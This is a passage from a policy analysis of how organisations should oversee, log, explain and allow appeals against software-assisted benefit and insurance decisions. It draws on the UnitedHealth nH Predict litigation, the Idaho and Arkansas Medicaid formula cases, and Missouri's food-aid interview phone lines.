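**Escalation** suits rare and expensive cases, and it need not cost much to run. If assessors referred 2 percent of 200,000 assessments a year, a panel would receive 4,000 cases. If three members each spent an hour on every case, they would need 12,000 hours, or about seven full-time staff. However, the person keeps the wrong result while the panel deliberates, which may be intolerable for someone who is deteriorating quickly. The organisation can fix this by letting the assessor's proposed result apply until the panel decides. If it restricts referrals to "exceptional" cases, it should also define the word, because an error that affects many people is by definition not exceptional.

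**Allowing overrides only in the person's favour** makes sense because a decision that is wrongly harsh does more harm than one that is wrongly lenient. Under the 2022 change to Australia's unemployment law, an official could spare someone a cancellation but could not use the new discretion to impose a harsher penalty. The same rule in Kentucky would have blocked the overrides that Albright studied, in which judges required money bail from defendants whom the recommendation would have released without it. The rule would not remove bias altogether, because assessors may be more generous to people who are articulate or who have a persistent relative with them.

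The cost of an override rule depends on how often staff use it. A programme that gives 10,000 people an average of $30,000 a year spends $300 million. If assessors raise 5 percent of recipients by one level, worth $8,000 each, the cost is $4 million, or 1.3 percent of the budget. That money would pay for about 133 more people at the average rate. A government may reasonably worry about this, but it can set aside a reserve for overrides and tighten the rules if overrides exceed it.

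For decisions about care or basic income, the best starting point is probably to let the person who carried out the assessment change the result in the individual's favour at once, with a short written reason, but require a second qualified person to agree to any reduction below the software's result. Unusually large increases could go to a panel, with the assessor's figure applying in the meantime. None of the Australian inquiries tested this arrangement, so an agency should try it in a few regions first and compare the results with those in other regions.

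Managers would then need to watch the override rate without turning it into a target. A rate near zero could mean that the software is excellent, that automation bias has set in, or that staff do not know they have the power. A rate of 30 percent in one office and 2 percent in another could reflect different clients or different habits. To find out which explanation is right, someone has to read a sample of the files, including those in which the assessor accepted the result. To check whether staff know about the power, an agency can simply give a few of them a test case with an obviously unsuitable result and ask them to change it.

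## Keeping an audit trail that shows what decided the case

Reading a sample of files can explain a low override rate only if the files show how staff reached each decision. If Helen Marsh's insurer stores only "two sessions denied, approved by reviewer", nobody can tell later whether the reviewer opened her surgeon's letter. The audit trail has to record this while the reviewer is working, because a year later the reviewer will not remember one shoulder case among several thousand.

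### What a record of one decision contains

A usable record includes the inputs, where each one came from, and when it arrived. The insurer should store a copy of the inputs, because a clinic may correct a code next month and membership data change daily. The record should also include the versions of the software and its rules, and the output exactly as the reviewer saw it. If a language model was used, the insurer should keep the instructions and documents given to the model and the text it produced, because the vendor may have retired that model by the time someone reviews the case.

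The human side of the record covers what the reviewer opened and for how long, any change to the result, and the reasons. It ends with a copy of the notice. Helen's entry might look like this:

| Part of the record | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Inputs and source | Electronic claim from the clinic, 3 March, 09:12: diagnosis code, treatment code, twelve dates. One scanned letter attached, not converted to text |
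| Software and rules | Claims software 8.4; physiotherapy rules version 31, in force since 1 February |
| Output | 09:12: pay ten sessions, deny two as not medically necessary |
| Review | Physician 117 (orthopaedics) opened the claim screen at 14:05 for 42 seconds. Letter not opened |
| Change to the result | None |
| Reasons | "Criteria not met", chosen from a menu |
| Notice | Standard denial letter sent 4 March; copy stored |

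An investigator could learn from this in five minutes that the software did not take Helen's fall into account, because it could not read the scanned letter. It recommended the denial before any person saw the claim, and the physician accepted the recommendation without opening the letter in the insurer's system. The rules had also changed a month earlier, so the investigator would have reason to check whether other physiotherapy patients began losing sessions in February.

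The entry does not prove that the denial was wrong, because that depends on the condition of Helen's shoulder and the terms of her plan. The physician might have heard about the second operation by phone. The 42 seconds could reflect carelessness or a manager's target. Even if the log had shown the letter open for 90 seconds, the investigator would know only that it was on the screen.

Audit entries are more informative in bulk. If 10,000 denied claims had attachments and reviewers opened none of the attachments in 7,000 of them, the insurer is not reviewing individual records, even if its manual requires it to. A single database query would show this. Storage is a weak reason not to keep these entries, because ten million of them at 50 kilobytes each take up 500 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. The scanned letters take more space, but insurers normally keep those anyway.

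### How trails fail

Citron found benefit systems with no audit trail, and even a company with large databases may not record the reasons for what its managers do. Julie Karger, a personnel director at UnitedHealth, said in a sworn statement filed with *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) that when someone leaves the company, the personnel system stores a standard code, such as "voluntary" or "involuntary", and generally no further explanation. Managers' notes are not part of the file. If naviHealth dismissed a case manager for missing its nH Predict target, the file might show only that the departure was involuntary.

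A log can also record that a reviewer clicked without recording what they read. Cigna's records included review times, yet the company and its patients are still arguing in court about what the doctors looked at.

Losing track of which version of the rules is in use can hide an error that affects hundreds of people. In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to set the weekly hours of home care for disabled people on Medicaid. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that a vendor had mistakenly installed a version that did not account for diabetes. A separate coding error concerning cerebral palsy gave hundreds of people the wrong hours, mostly too few. A lawsuit exposed both faults. If the state had stored the version and inputs with every decision, and checked that version against the one it had approved, it could have found the wrong version itself and listed everyone affected.

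When a vendor holds the data, an insurer or agency can cite the vendor's other customers as a reason to withhold it. UnitedHealth objected to producing naviHealth's older records partly because they contain health information about patients of the other insurers that naviHealth serves. An insurer or agency that hires a vendor should therefore require its own copy of every decision record, kept separate from the records of the vendor's other clients.

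Even a complete log is useless if nobody examines it. In Australia's unlawful benefit cancellations, the records showed the same time for each failure and the resulting cancellation. If anyone had checked those times, they could have seen that nobody was making the separate decision the law required.

Sometimes the records exist, but the people who need them cannot get them. This hurt three of the patients suing Cigna, who could not show that PxDx had processed their bills. The families suing UnitedHealth have obtained far more records, but it took them more than two years.

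### The dispute over UnitedHealth's records

The plaintiffs in *Lokken v. UnitedHealth* first requested documents in May 2025, a year and a half after filing suit. By February 2026 UnitedHealth had produced nearly 55,000 pages. These included 18,690 pages of administrative records on the named plaintiffs' claims, or about 2,300 for each of the eight patients, but the two sides still disagreed about what had decided those claims.

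In *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026), the plaintiffs complained that UnitedHealth refused to search for records about how naviHealth developed nH Predict, why UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, and whether managers disciplined staff who departed from the tool's forecasts. UnitedHealth called the requests a "fishing expedition" and argued that records of how it used the tool would be enough to show who or what made the coverage decisions.

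Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ruled on 9 March 2026. Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that the plaintiffs won at least something in six of seven categories, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) grants part of what they wanted in all seven. "Post-acute care" in the table means nursing or rehabilitation after a hospital stay.

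| What the plaintiffs wanted | UnitedHealth's objection | What the judge ordered | What the judge refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies and training for post-acute claims, and all analysis of nH Predict | It did not use the tool before July 2019, or in rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute hospitals | Records on skilled nursing facilities since January 2017, and all documents discussing nH Predict | Records on the other facilities, and on compliance with general medical standards |
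| Records of the tool's development and use, and its developers' names | Records of its use would be enough; the code is irrelevant | Documents on its design, goals, approval and use; the names | Data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines |
| Records of the naviHealth purchase, and company finances | Seeking profit is not bad faith; lawyers would have to check many confidential documents | Purchase records about post-acute claims or expected savings on them | General value, revenue and profit figures |
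| Records of internal and government investigations | Too broad for a heavily regulated company | Records of government investigations into nH Predict, or into AI used on post-acute claims | Internal investigations of other algorithms and AI tools |
| Staff evaluations, pay and discipline | Staff privacy; thousands of files to search by hand; coordinators cannot deny care | Records since November 2017 for care coordinators and medical directors who make post-acute recommendations | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth staff |
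| The internal AI Review Board's work on nH Predict, and its members' names | Breaking an internal policy does not breach a patient's contract | Both | Nothing |
| Names of everyone involved in notices ending coverage, and of staff trainers | Thousands of people; it had already named the plaintiffs' doctors and nine trainers | Names and contact details of staff in 300 patients' cases, and everyone who taught staff to use nH Predict | Names of staff in all other cases |

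UnitedHealth supported its objection about staff records with Karger's estimate that collecting one employee's file takes at least an hour, because the records are in at least three databases that can't be searched by keyword. For the 2,300 clinicians now at naviHealth, that makes at least 2,300 hours, or $115,000 at an assumed $50 an hour, and former employees would add to this. The sum is modest for a proposed nationwide class action, and it results largely from how the company stores its files. If courts readily accepted such estimates, organisations would benefit from keeping untidy records. Elkins limited the request to certain roles, but those roles include most of naviHealth's clinicians.

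According to Hilton, in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*, the company had 21 days to comply and then asked for 30 more, citing the volume and complexity of nearly a decade of records. The plaintiffs did not object, but the two sides have since disagreed about UnitedHealth's price bids to Medicare, which the plaintiffs want so they can calculate what members overpaid. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, they accuse the company of refusing to respond unless they accepted its new legal defence.

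Potter (2026) reported in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that the suit was still pending in late September. The public may never see some of the evidence, because both sides have asked the court to keep certain documents confidential (*Joint Motion to Continue Sealing*, 2026).

### Why records about a tool's purpose matter

A log for one of these patients might show that a medical director opened the file, cited Medicare's criteria and ended coverage. It would look much the same whether the doctor had weighed the evidence independently or approved a case that a coordinator had built around the forecast.

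Allysia Druga, a naviHealth vice president, acknowledged in a sworn statement that from 2019 the company's procedure was to run an nH Predict report when staff referred a request for nursing-home care to a medical director. The company ended this practice in May 2023 and maintains that the directors never relied on the tool to deny care. A good log could show whether a director opened the report, but not whether it changed the director's mind. Druga also said that nH Predict helps coordinators choose the dates for reviewing whether a patient still needs care. So the tool's forecast could affect when a patient faces a possible denial even if the medical director never sees it.

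Records of the tool's purpose help an investigator decide which explanation is more likely. If UnitedHealth planned its purchase of naviHealth expecting savings from shorter stays, and managers then evaluated coordinators on length of stay, a run of denials on the forecast date would look less like a coincidence. Elkins accepted this reasoning and let the plaintiffs find out what the developers hoped to achieve and whether they had designed the tool to replace physicians' decisions.

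The judge also ordered records from before UnitedHealth adopted the tool, so the plaintiffs can compare the company's practices before and after. According to Senate figures the plaintiffs cite, UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute claims rose from 8.7 percent in 2019 to 22.7 percent in 2022. Changes in training, pay or instructions over that period might help explain the increase.

UnitedHealth reasonably argues that motives do not breach a contract. Staff may ignore a tool that executives bought to save money, and managers may turn a harmless planning aid into a quota. Records of a tool's purpose can suggest what to look for, but establishing whether it happened requires case logs and testimony. An organisation should therefore keep, alongside its case logs, a file on each tool with the original business case, test results, approvals and any staff targets linked to the output.

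Source code matters less in this lawsuit than in the Arkansas case, because the plaintiffs claim that the wrong party made the decisions, not that the software miscalculated. In Arkansas the calculation was wrong, and nobody could have confirmed the diabetes error without examining the rules.

### Access to evidence and success in court

The UnitedHealth plaintiffs expect documents to help them win, and Stewart's study of 168 cases appears to support them. Challengers with at least partial access to evidence nearly always succeeded, while those without it nearly always failed. Whether this shows that access caused the success depends on how Stewart chose the cases.

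Stewart searched two legal databases, reviewed about 800 results, and added enforcement actions by American regulators and cases from academic surveys, journalism and advocacy groups. A case qualified if an algorithm played a material part in a decision against someone, that person or a representative formally challenged the decision, and the case had a documented outcome or enough history to be classified. "Full" access meant obtaining the inputs, the outputs, and either the system's logic or comparable cases. "Partial" access meant having the outputs or being able to infer patterns from overall data. Success meant a judgment, an injunction, a regulator's formal finding or a settlement of at least $50,000.

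Among resolved cases, challengers succeeded in 56 of 58 with partial access to evidence and 45 of 51 with full access. All six losses with full access were against online platforms, and Stewart attributes them to a federal law that shields platforms from liability. Challengers also lost all four cases in which the organisation explained its decision in detail but they had no access to evidence.

Stewart gives several reasons why this does not prove that access causes success. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, and claimants whose evidence reveals nothing wrong may drop out. A strong case may also persuade a judge to order disclosure and then win on its merits. Some of the link between access and success also comes from how Stewart selected the cases. Those taken from the regulators' files were consent decrees, formal findings and settlements above $50,000, nearly all of which count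 as successes by definition, and regulators can usually demand evidence.

The group without access is also very small. Stewart's tables show 11 or 13 resolved cases, while the full list contains 14. Three of those were drivers' disputes with Uber and Lyft that failed because of arbitration clauses, and better evidence about the algorithm would probably not have changed those outcomes.

Stewart's argument for a right to evidence rests on fairness, so it does not depend on the causal claim. Under the proposal, anyone who receives an adverse decision could submit up to 50 altered versions of their own case to the software and see whether the result changes. The organisation would have to use the version of the software that made the original decision, and if it had not kept that version, the presumption would favour the claimant. Helen would find this method limited, because the claim form has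 no field for a second operation. But if no change she could enter made the software take account of her fall, that would be useful evidence for her appeal.

### Logging duties and the right to see a claim file

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems run. The companies that make these systems and the organisations that use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Like the Act's oversight rules, these duties start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk benefit and insurance systems. They do not apply to systems already in use by then unless the design changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

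The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. A benefits agency could therefore comply without recording which documents a caseworker opened. Six months is also short for a dispute about a denial. UnitedHealth stopped paying for Gene Lokken's rehabilitation in 2022, and his family's lawyers did not request the company's documents until 2025.

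In the United States, people can already see much of their own file. Under the Labor Department's ERISA rules, members of employer health plans can get the documents relevant to a denied claim for free. These include anything the plan considered or generated in making the decision, even material it did not rely on, so a software score should be covered. Federal health privacy rules also let people request the records that an insurer, or a vendor acting for it, used to make decisions about them. The insurer normally has 30 days to respond. People appealing a Medicaid decision can examine their case file before the hearing. Medicare Advantage patients who challenge the end of nursing-home coverage can get copies of what the insurer sent to the independent reviewer.

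These rights help only if the organisation created a record. They do not normally cover other people's claims, the tool's business case or the targets that managers set. To get those, a claimant usually has to sue or persuade a regulator to investigate.

### Privacy, trade secrets and surveillance of staff

An audit trail puts a lot of sensitive information in one place, which is a good reason to restrict who can read it, replace names with codes when auditors study patterns, and delete entries once the time for appeals and lawsuits has passed. But it does little to justify refusing Helen her own record. UnitedHealth's concern about other insurers' patients is more substantial, though storing each client's records separately would largely address it.

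Trade secrecy deserves less weight when a formula determines someone's care. Richard Eppink of the American Civil Liberties Union in Idaho recalled in 2017 that the state's Medicaid programme had refused to disclose the formula it used to cut disabled people's care budgets, calling it a trade secret. A court ordered the programme to disclose it, and in 2016 the judge found the formula so unreliable that using it violated due process.

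A company may still have secrets worth protecting, and courts can examine them without publishing them. In February 2025 the European Court of Justice ruled that a company claiming secrecy must show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the customer may see. The case concerned an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit check. Disclosing how fraud detection works needs more caution, since the details could help people evade it. Stewart would allow access to those details only through licensed representatives or other intermediaries.

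Staff have good reason to worry about a log of every document they open. Cigna already ranked its doctors' speed on monthly scorecards, and a manager could use reading times in the same way. If managers instead demanded a minimum reading time, reviewers could leave a letter open while they answered email. An employer can reduce both risks by showing individual reading times only to independent auditors and team averages to line managers. Auditors should still follow up extreme cases, such as a doctor who denies 60,000 claims in a month. The log should also include managers' targets and instructions, so that a reviewer who spent 42 seconds on Helen's claim does not take all the blame for a quota that someone else set.

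## Telling people what was decided and why

An auditor could learn from the log that nobody opened the surgeon's letter. Helen Marsh could have pointed out the same mistake within a week if the insurer had told her which documents it used. But she never sees the log, so she has to work out what went wrong from the notice.

### What a notice has to do

A notice first has to reach the person. Michigan sent its fraud questionnaires to online accounts that many people no longer checked. The notice should also give the decision as an amount of money, a number of hours or a date, because a tenant who reads only "Your benefits have been adjusted" won't know whether she can pay the rent.

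The notice should include both the rule and the facts behind the decision, because Helen could challenge either. She could show that the insurer missed her fall when it applied the ten-session rule, or argue that it misread the plan. If software recommended the decision, the notice should mention that too, so that she knows to ask what data it used and to check, for example, whether the insurer has attached another patient's record to hers. She also needs to know the deadline for appealing, where to send the appeal and, if she already receives the benefit, whether it continues while she appeals.

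Suppose the insurer's standard letter reads:

> We have completed our review of your claim. We cannot pay for some services because they did not meet our criteria for medical necessity. You may have the right to appeal. Please see your plan documents.

Helen cannot tell from this which sessions the insurer refused, what the criteria are or what evidence would satisfy them. A usable version, with invented details, might read:

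> Dear Ms Marsh, we paid for ten of your twelve physiotherapy sessions. We did not pay for the last two, on 20 and 27 February, and your clinic may bill you $240 for them. Your plan pays for ten sessions after a shoulder operation, and for more if medical evidence shows that you still need treatment (physiotherapy rules, version 31). The only information we used was your clinic's claim form, which gives your diagnosis, your treatment and the twelve dates, and we found no such evidence in it. We also received a scanned letter from your surgeon, but we did not read it. Our claims software recommended this decision, and a physician approved it. A second operation or a setback during your recovery could change the result. If you had either, please tell us when it happened and send any medical note you have. You can appeal by phone, by post or online until 31 August. A physician who took no part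 in this decision will read your whole file and reply within 60 days. You can also call us for a free copy of your file, an interpreter or help with your appeal.

Software could fill in most of this denial notice from the audit trail, but the sentence about the surgeon's letter is awkward. An employee who had to send the notice would probably read the surgeon's letter first, and might then reverse the denial. Specific notices may lead to more appeals, including weak ones, but they also help people see when a denial is correct and an appeal would waste their time.

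### Idaho's budget formula

Adults with developmental disabilities in Idaho sued the state's Department of Health and Welfare in January 2012, after it reduced the Medicaid budgets that pay for their care at home. In their complaint, as quoted by Courthouse News, they alleged cuts of up to 42 percent under a secret method. The state had refused to disclose this formula, claiming it was a trade secret. The case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, came to cover everyone in a programme of about 3,600 people.

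An assessor visited each person and ticked boxes on a form about needs such as feeding and mobility. Software then used the answers to calculate a dollar amount. For one plaintiff, it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and made further adjustments. These figures come from the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016).

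The notice told people that the department had calculated their budget from the form, but not why the budget was lower than the year before. ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance* quotes Judge Lynn Winmill's objection that the notice did not explain "which combination of factors actually affected each participant's budget". The judge ordered the state to restore the earlier budgets until it had an adequate notice. Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the extension of that order to the whole programme.

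A later draft of the notice was nearly adequate. It had a box for changes that the assessor had "observed or verified". Judge Winmill noticed that an assessor who had relied entirely on a relative's comments could tick this box and write nothing more, leaving the person with no idea what to dispute. He suggested separate boxes for "observed" and "verified", with a required explanation beside "verified".

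Once the plaintiffs' lawyers could examine the formula, they found that the department had built it on very poor data. The department had started with 3,512 records and discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Many of the remaining records had identity numbers that matched nothing in its systems, and one listed a budget of $24 million. The software used 733 records, 21 percent of the original total.

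The department replied that 733 was a large enough sample and that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed. But a large sample can still be unrepresentative, and this one substantially underrepresented one region. The average also does not show how many participants got too little. The department's own staff estimated that the formula gave too little to 10 to 15 percent of participants, or 360 to 540 people. Before the state abolished staff reviews, they had led to increases in 62 percent of the budgets reviewed. People with low budgets were probably more likely to ask for a review, so the formula's overall error rate may have been much lower than 62 percent.

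In March 2016 the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho held that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, violating due process. The court gave the department 90 days to produce plans for improving and regularly testing it. A good notice would not have been enough for many participants, since one service coordinator testified that most of her clients could not read it. The court found that 859 people had no legal guardian and did not live with a close relative, so it required the department to find a competent helper for each person before confirming a cut.

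The plaintiffs also won the public the right to inspect and copy the state's budget methods. Replacing the formula has taken much longer. The court approved a settlement in 2016 that required a new system, and in 2024 it appointed a special master to speed up the work. According to ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the state had still not introduced a fair system by November 2025, though "fair" is the judgement of the ACLU, which represents the plaintiffs.

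### Arkansas's care hours

Arkansas had a simpler formula, but its own officials could not explain it. Until 2016, a nurse visited each disabled or elderly person in the state's home-care programme and decided how many hours of help to give. *ARChoices*, a guide for recipients from Legal Aid of Arkansas, describes the system that replaced this. The nurse still asked more than 280 questions, but an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs) used the answers to sort people into 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours. The state admitted in court documents that it had lost the data it had used to set those hours. The director of the division in charge and senior staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could explain it.

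The state's review in May 2016 found that 47 percent of recipients, or about 4,000 people, had lost hours. One was Ethel Jacobs, who was 90 and bedridden and had advanced dementia. Her care fell from 46 hours a week to 35, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016). At her trial, Brant Fries, who invented the algorithm, found that the state's software had put her in a less severe group than it should have. Neither she nor her son could have discovered this from a notice that gave only her new hours.

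Jacobs won her claim about the notice but lost a separate claim that the state lacked ascertainable standards (*Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie*, U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, 2016). The state had to restore her hours until it explained in writing the specific reasons for the cut, and it promised to correct its notices for everyone else.

Seven other recipients then sued in state court, in a case usually known as *Ledgerwood*. They argued that the state had not properly told the public about RUGs before adopting it, and alleged an average cut of 43 percent. In 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting their hours, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. In May 2018 the trial judge, Wendell Griffen, barred the state from using RUGs for anyone until it adopted the rule properly. The programme had about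 8,000 people, according to the Associated Press (2018). According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, the public notice had not described the specific nature and significance of the change.

A ruling of this kind does not require a better formula. The state adopted RUGs again under an emergency rule, and legislators later approved the rules, although a chairman of the reviewing subcommittee said RUGs was "not the system we want", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reports. The state had few alternatives at the time. According to the newspaper, federal Medicaid officials had told the state that they would not approve a return to nurses' discretion, which they considered subjective.

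Arkansas later switched to another assessment tool, and the dispute over notices started again. Jacquelyn Dearmore, a 71-year-old with leukaemia, sued in 2020 after the state cut her care from 33 hours a week to 24. Her lawyers said the notices were still inadequate, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. She and two others had also lost care while their appeals were pending. The state agreed to pay each of the three $120,000, revise its notices, allow 35 days to appeal instead of 30, and continue benefits automatically during a timely appeal, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023).

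Other disputes over AI systems show the same gap between winning and getting results. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 of them and found that organisations often respond by avoiding scrutiny, delaying or making strategic concessions. The paper advises challengers to treat implementation as a separate stage that needs continued pressure. Its cases were chosen because they were well documented and high-impact, so the findings do not show how common these responses are.

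### Missouri's interview line

Missouri sent each person who applied for food aid a letter with instructions to phone for an interview. Applicants knew they had to call, but many could not complete the interview. If they had not done so within 30 days, the software automatically denied the application, even if they had tried to get through.

The order in *Holmes et al v. Knodell*, from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri, describes how the phone system turned people away. When the queue was full, the system added two hours to a caller's estimated wait and ended the call if the total ran past closing time. At 2 p.m., with the lines open until 6, it rejected anyone whose estimated wait was more than two hours. In July 2023 it turned away 64,053 calls. By then the state had changed its label for such calls from "deflected" to "redirected".

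The alternatives were little better. The state phoned applicants, but most got only one call, and anyone who said they had no time to talk never got another. Callers could book an appointment only after they had reached the queue. The whole state had 15 phone appointments an hour, or 180 in a twelve-hour day, while the list of applicants to call usually had between 1,300 and 2,500 people on it each day.

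The state denied almost 60,000 applications in 2023 because the applicant had not completed an interview. A letter stating that the applicant "failed to complete an interview" would be accurate in all these cases, but it would give someone who had called twenty times the same explanation as someone who had never called. The state could have told these applicants apart by matching phone records to applications before each denial, because callers to the interview line entered a case number or Social Security number.

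In May 2024 a federal court ruled that Missouri had violated federal food-aid and disability law. A year later, it ordered the state to stop denying people who had made reasonable attempts to be interviewed. NCLEJ's *Federal Court Orders Missouri to Take Remedial Action to Improve SNAP Program* (2025), a statement from the applicants' lawyers, lists the other requirements, including an average wait of no more than 20 minutes for 90 percent of callers. In March 2025 the average wait was still almost 50 minutes.

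### A queueing model of the call centre

The judge could order Missouri to shorten waits but not tell it how many staff it needed. Daw and colleagues built a mathematical model to work out that number, using daily reports from four of the state's call centres between September 2021 and December 2023.

Call centres often plan their staffing with a formula called Erlang-A, which assumes that a caller who hangs up never calls again. That assumption may suit a shop, but people who need food aid have nowhere else to go. In a model of food-aid calls, some people who hang up try again within hours, others days later, and the rest give up. Some who get through have to call back with more documents, and everyone who enrols must be interviewed again after six months.

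Over time, as many people must leave this system each day as enter it, either by leaving the programme after enrolling or by giving up. When the centre is overloaded, the number who give up each day is therefore

*L* = *A* − *f* × *c* × *s*

where *A* is the number of new applicants a day, *c* the number of staff, *s* the successful interviews each completes in a day, and *f* the share of enrolled people who leave the programme before they need another interview. Suppose 600 people a day start to apply, and 50 staff each complete 16 successful interviews, or 800 in total. If half of those enrolled later leave without needing another interview, *L* is 600 − 400, so 200 people a day give up. The state could hire 25 more staff to bring this to zero. If it instead doubled the time between interviews, *f* would rise from a half to two-thirds, and about 67 people a day would give up.

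A Missouri centre had 52 staff. Under the standard formula, Erlang-A, it would need 125 to bring the average wait below one minute, and under the new model it would need 194. The two formulas gave almost the same answer for centres with other call patterns. The study estimated that the state could meet its target of waits under two minutes without hiring anyone if it cut the length of each call by 75 percent. At this centre, that would shorten a 22-minute call to five and a half minutes, which seems too short for a full eligibility interview. With 50 extra staff, halving the length of calls would be enough.

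Daw and colleagues had no data on how many callers gave up for good, so they tried a range of plausible values. The model is therefore better for comparing remedies than for predicting exact wait times. It also cannot estimate one applicant's chance of getting through within 30 days, which matters most for a fair denial.

### Three kinds of explanation

An organisation can explain a decision by stating the general rule, by listing the facts that mattered in this case, or by describing a change that would have led to a different result. The last is called a counterfactual explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed it in 2017 as a way to explain an automated decision without disclosing the software's inner workings.

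| Explanation | What Helen would learn | How she could use it | What she still would not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | The plan pays for ten sessions, or more if medically necessary | Compare the rule with her plan | Which facts the insurer used |
| Factors in this case | The insurer counted twelve sessions and found no evidence of a setback | Supply the missing fact | Whether that fact would be enough |
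| Change that would alter the result | With a second operation on file, the insurer would have paid for all twelve | Send proof of the operation | Whether the rule itself is lawful |

Counterfactuals are the most practical of these, but they can mislead. Several changes might reverse a decision, and an organisation could choose to mention only the least useful one. Some changes are impossible. The Idaho plaintiff could not change her age, for which the formula subtracted $3,190.68 from her budget. Knowing about the deduction would still let her check the recorded age and ask why it reduced her budget. A counterfactual can also make a bad rule look like the applicant's problem to solve.

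The model notice uses all three because each provides something the others lack. Even with such a notice, a person may understand a decision but be unable to challenge it. Stewart gives the example of a woman who is told that her risk score was 0.73 but cannot verify the score or test what would change it. In Stewart's 168 cases, the main obstacle was lack of access to evidence in 74 percent and lack of any explanation in only 7 percent. The 7 percent figure probably understates how often people get no explanation, because those people may never reach court.

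### The right to an explanation in Europe

European data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a fully automated decision. In February 2025 the European Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the case about the €10-a-month phone contract. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation satisfies this duty. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

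A general description of credit scoring would therefore not be enough, but an account of the factors in her case, or a good counterfactual, could be. She has to ask for the information, though. Even after the SCHUFA ruling, an organisation whose staff review each case can argue that the decision was not fully automated and that the right therefore does not apply.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act closes part of this gap. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and they consider those effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision need not be fully automated, so this right still applies when a human signs off on it. A separate article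 requires organisations to tell people that they are using such a system.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers decisions on eligibility for public benefits, but it does not clearly cover health insurance denials, and neither do the Act's other high-risk rules. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and other laws can restrict it. People probably cannot rely on it until December 2027, when the postponed rules defining high-risk systems take effect. The Act does not specify how detailed an explanation of a decision's "main elements" must be. An agency might argue that "your assessed needs have changed" is enough, which is roughly what Idaho told people before the court intervened.

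### Fraud and trade secrets

Agencies sometimes have good reason to withhold details. If an agency publishes the exact income mismatch that triggers a fraud investigation, some people will stay just below it. But the agency can keep secret how it chooses whom to investigate and still show an accused person the wage record it relied on. If it has no evidence apart from the score, it should investigate further before deciding against the person.

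Another risk of disclosing the rules for assessing need is that people may exaggerate. Legal Aid of Arkansas' guide lists the scores a nurse can give and the conditions that affect hours, such as pressure sores, and a dishonest applicant could use that list. The guide also advises people to be realistic about what they can do and to write down every fall, which should make assessments more accurate. The nurse can watch the person move and check medical records, so lying is harder than on an online form. Australia's published home-care rules leave out the equations behind part of the score, so no applicant there, honest or not, can check the whole calculation.

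In Idaho, assessors used a copyrighted booklet of questions to assess people receiving care, and the department did not let those people use it as evidence at their hearings. The publisher feared lost sales and rehearsed answers. Judge Winmill weighed the publisher's interests against those of the people receiving care. He noted that assessors copied scores from the booklet by hand and that a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. He required the department to let people use the parts they needed for an appeal, and suggested limiting this to the scoring pages and worksheets, under an order keeping those pages confidential.

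An agency can avoid much of this conflict by requiring disclosure in the purchase contract for the software. Arkansas's vendor had put Ethel Jacobs in the wrong group, and her lawyers could prove it because the algorithm's inventor could work out the right one. If only the vendor had known the formula, nobody outside the company could have checked her hours.

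## Running appeals that correct errors

Suppose Helen Marsh gets the clearer letter, sees that the insurer never read what her surgeon wrote, and phones to appeal. A physician reads the whole file and the insurer pays the $240. But the software still cannot read scanned letters, so it keeps denying sessions to other patients whose evidence is scanned, and most of them will never appeal. Australia's Robodebt scheme lasted as long as it did partly because officials treated each successful appeal as a closed case.

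### Stages, deadlines and payment meanwhile

The table lists the main American federal rules. In Medicaid managed care, private plans run a state's Medicaid coverage. An administrative law judge holds hearings for a government agency.

| Programme | First appeal | Later stages | Payment or care meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer and individual health plans | To the plan within 180 days. It decides within 30 days before treatment, 60 days after treatment, or 72 hours if urgent | External review by an independent organisation, which the patient must request within four months and which normally takes up to 45 days; then court | The plan must keep covering a course of treatment it has already approved during the internal appeal. Otherwise it pays only if the patient wins |
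| Medicare Advantage | To the plan within 65 days, with similar time limits for its decision | Automatic independent review if the plan upholds its denial; then an administrative law judge, the Medicare Appeals Council and court | The plan generally pays for disputed care only if the patient wins |
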